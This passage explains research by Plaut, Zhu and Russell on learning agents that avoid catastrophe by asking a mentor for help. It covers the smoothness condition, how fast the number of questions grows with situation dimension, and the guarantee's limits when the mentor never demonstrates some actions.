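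Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, without further assumptions, there are cases in which any agent must either ask for help constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one. A low average risk is not enough, because the risk accumulates over many actions. If each of 1,000 trips has a 0.1 per cent chance of irreparable harm, the chance of harm on at least one trip is 63 per cent.

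They then show that the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and its rate of asking can both approach zero under two main conditions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that a program could learn if mistakes were harmless. The mentor's action in one situation must also be nearly as safe in similar situations. If μ(s, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a in situation s, and m(s) is the mentor's action there, this second condition is

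| μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′)) | ≤ L × distance(s, s′),

where L is a constant that the agent does not need to know.

The 2025 paper extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. The agent predicts the mentor's action and looks for a similar stored situation in which the mentor took that action. If none is close enough, the agent asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions.

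Over T steps, with each situation described by n numbers, the limit on the number of questions grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table omits constant factors and uses a T of one million.

| Numbers describing a situation | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 10 | 53% |

With ten numbers, the share would fall to 1 per cent only after about 10^44 steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that improvement is very slow when n is large, and suggest that starting with a set of demonstrations could help greatly. Their agent must also measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which no current system can do. The result shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but it does not give a hospital a practical schedule for questions.

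The guarantee compares the agent only with its mentor. If the worker always takes A, the robot can meet the guarantee by always taking A, and if it asks what the worker would do, the answer will always be A. Kosoy showed in 2019 that an agent can eventually do as well as possible if its mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one, but this worker never takes B. However many times the worker demonstrates A, the robot won't learn whether B is acceptable. It has to ask about B directly, and one yes-or-no answer can be enough.
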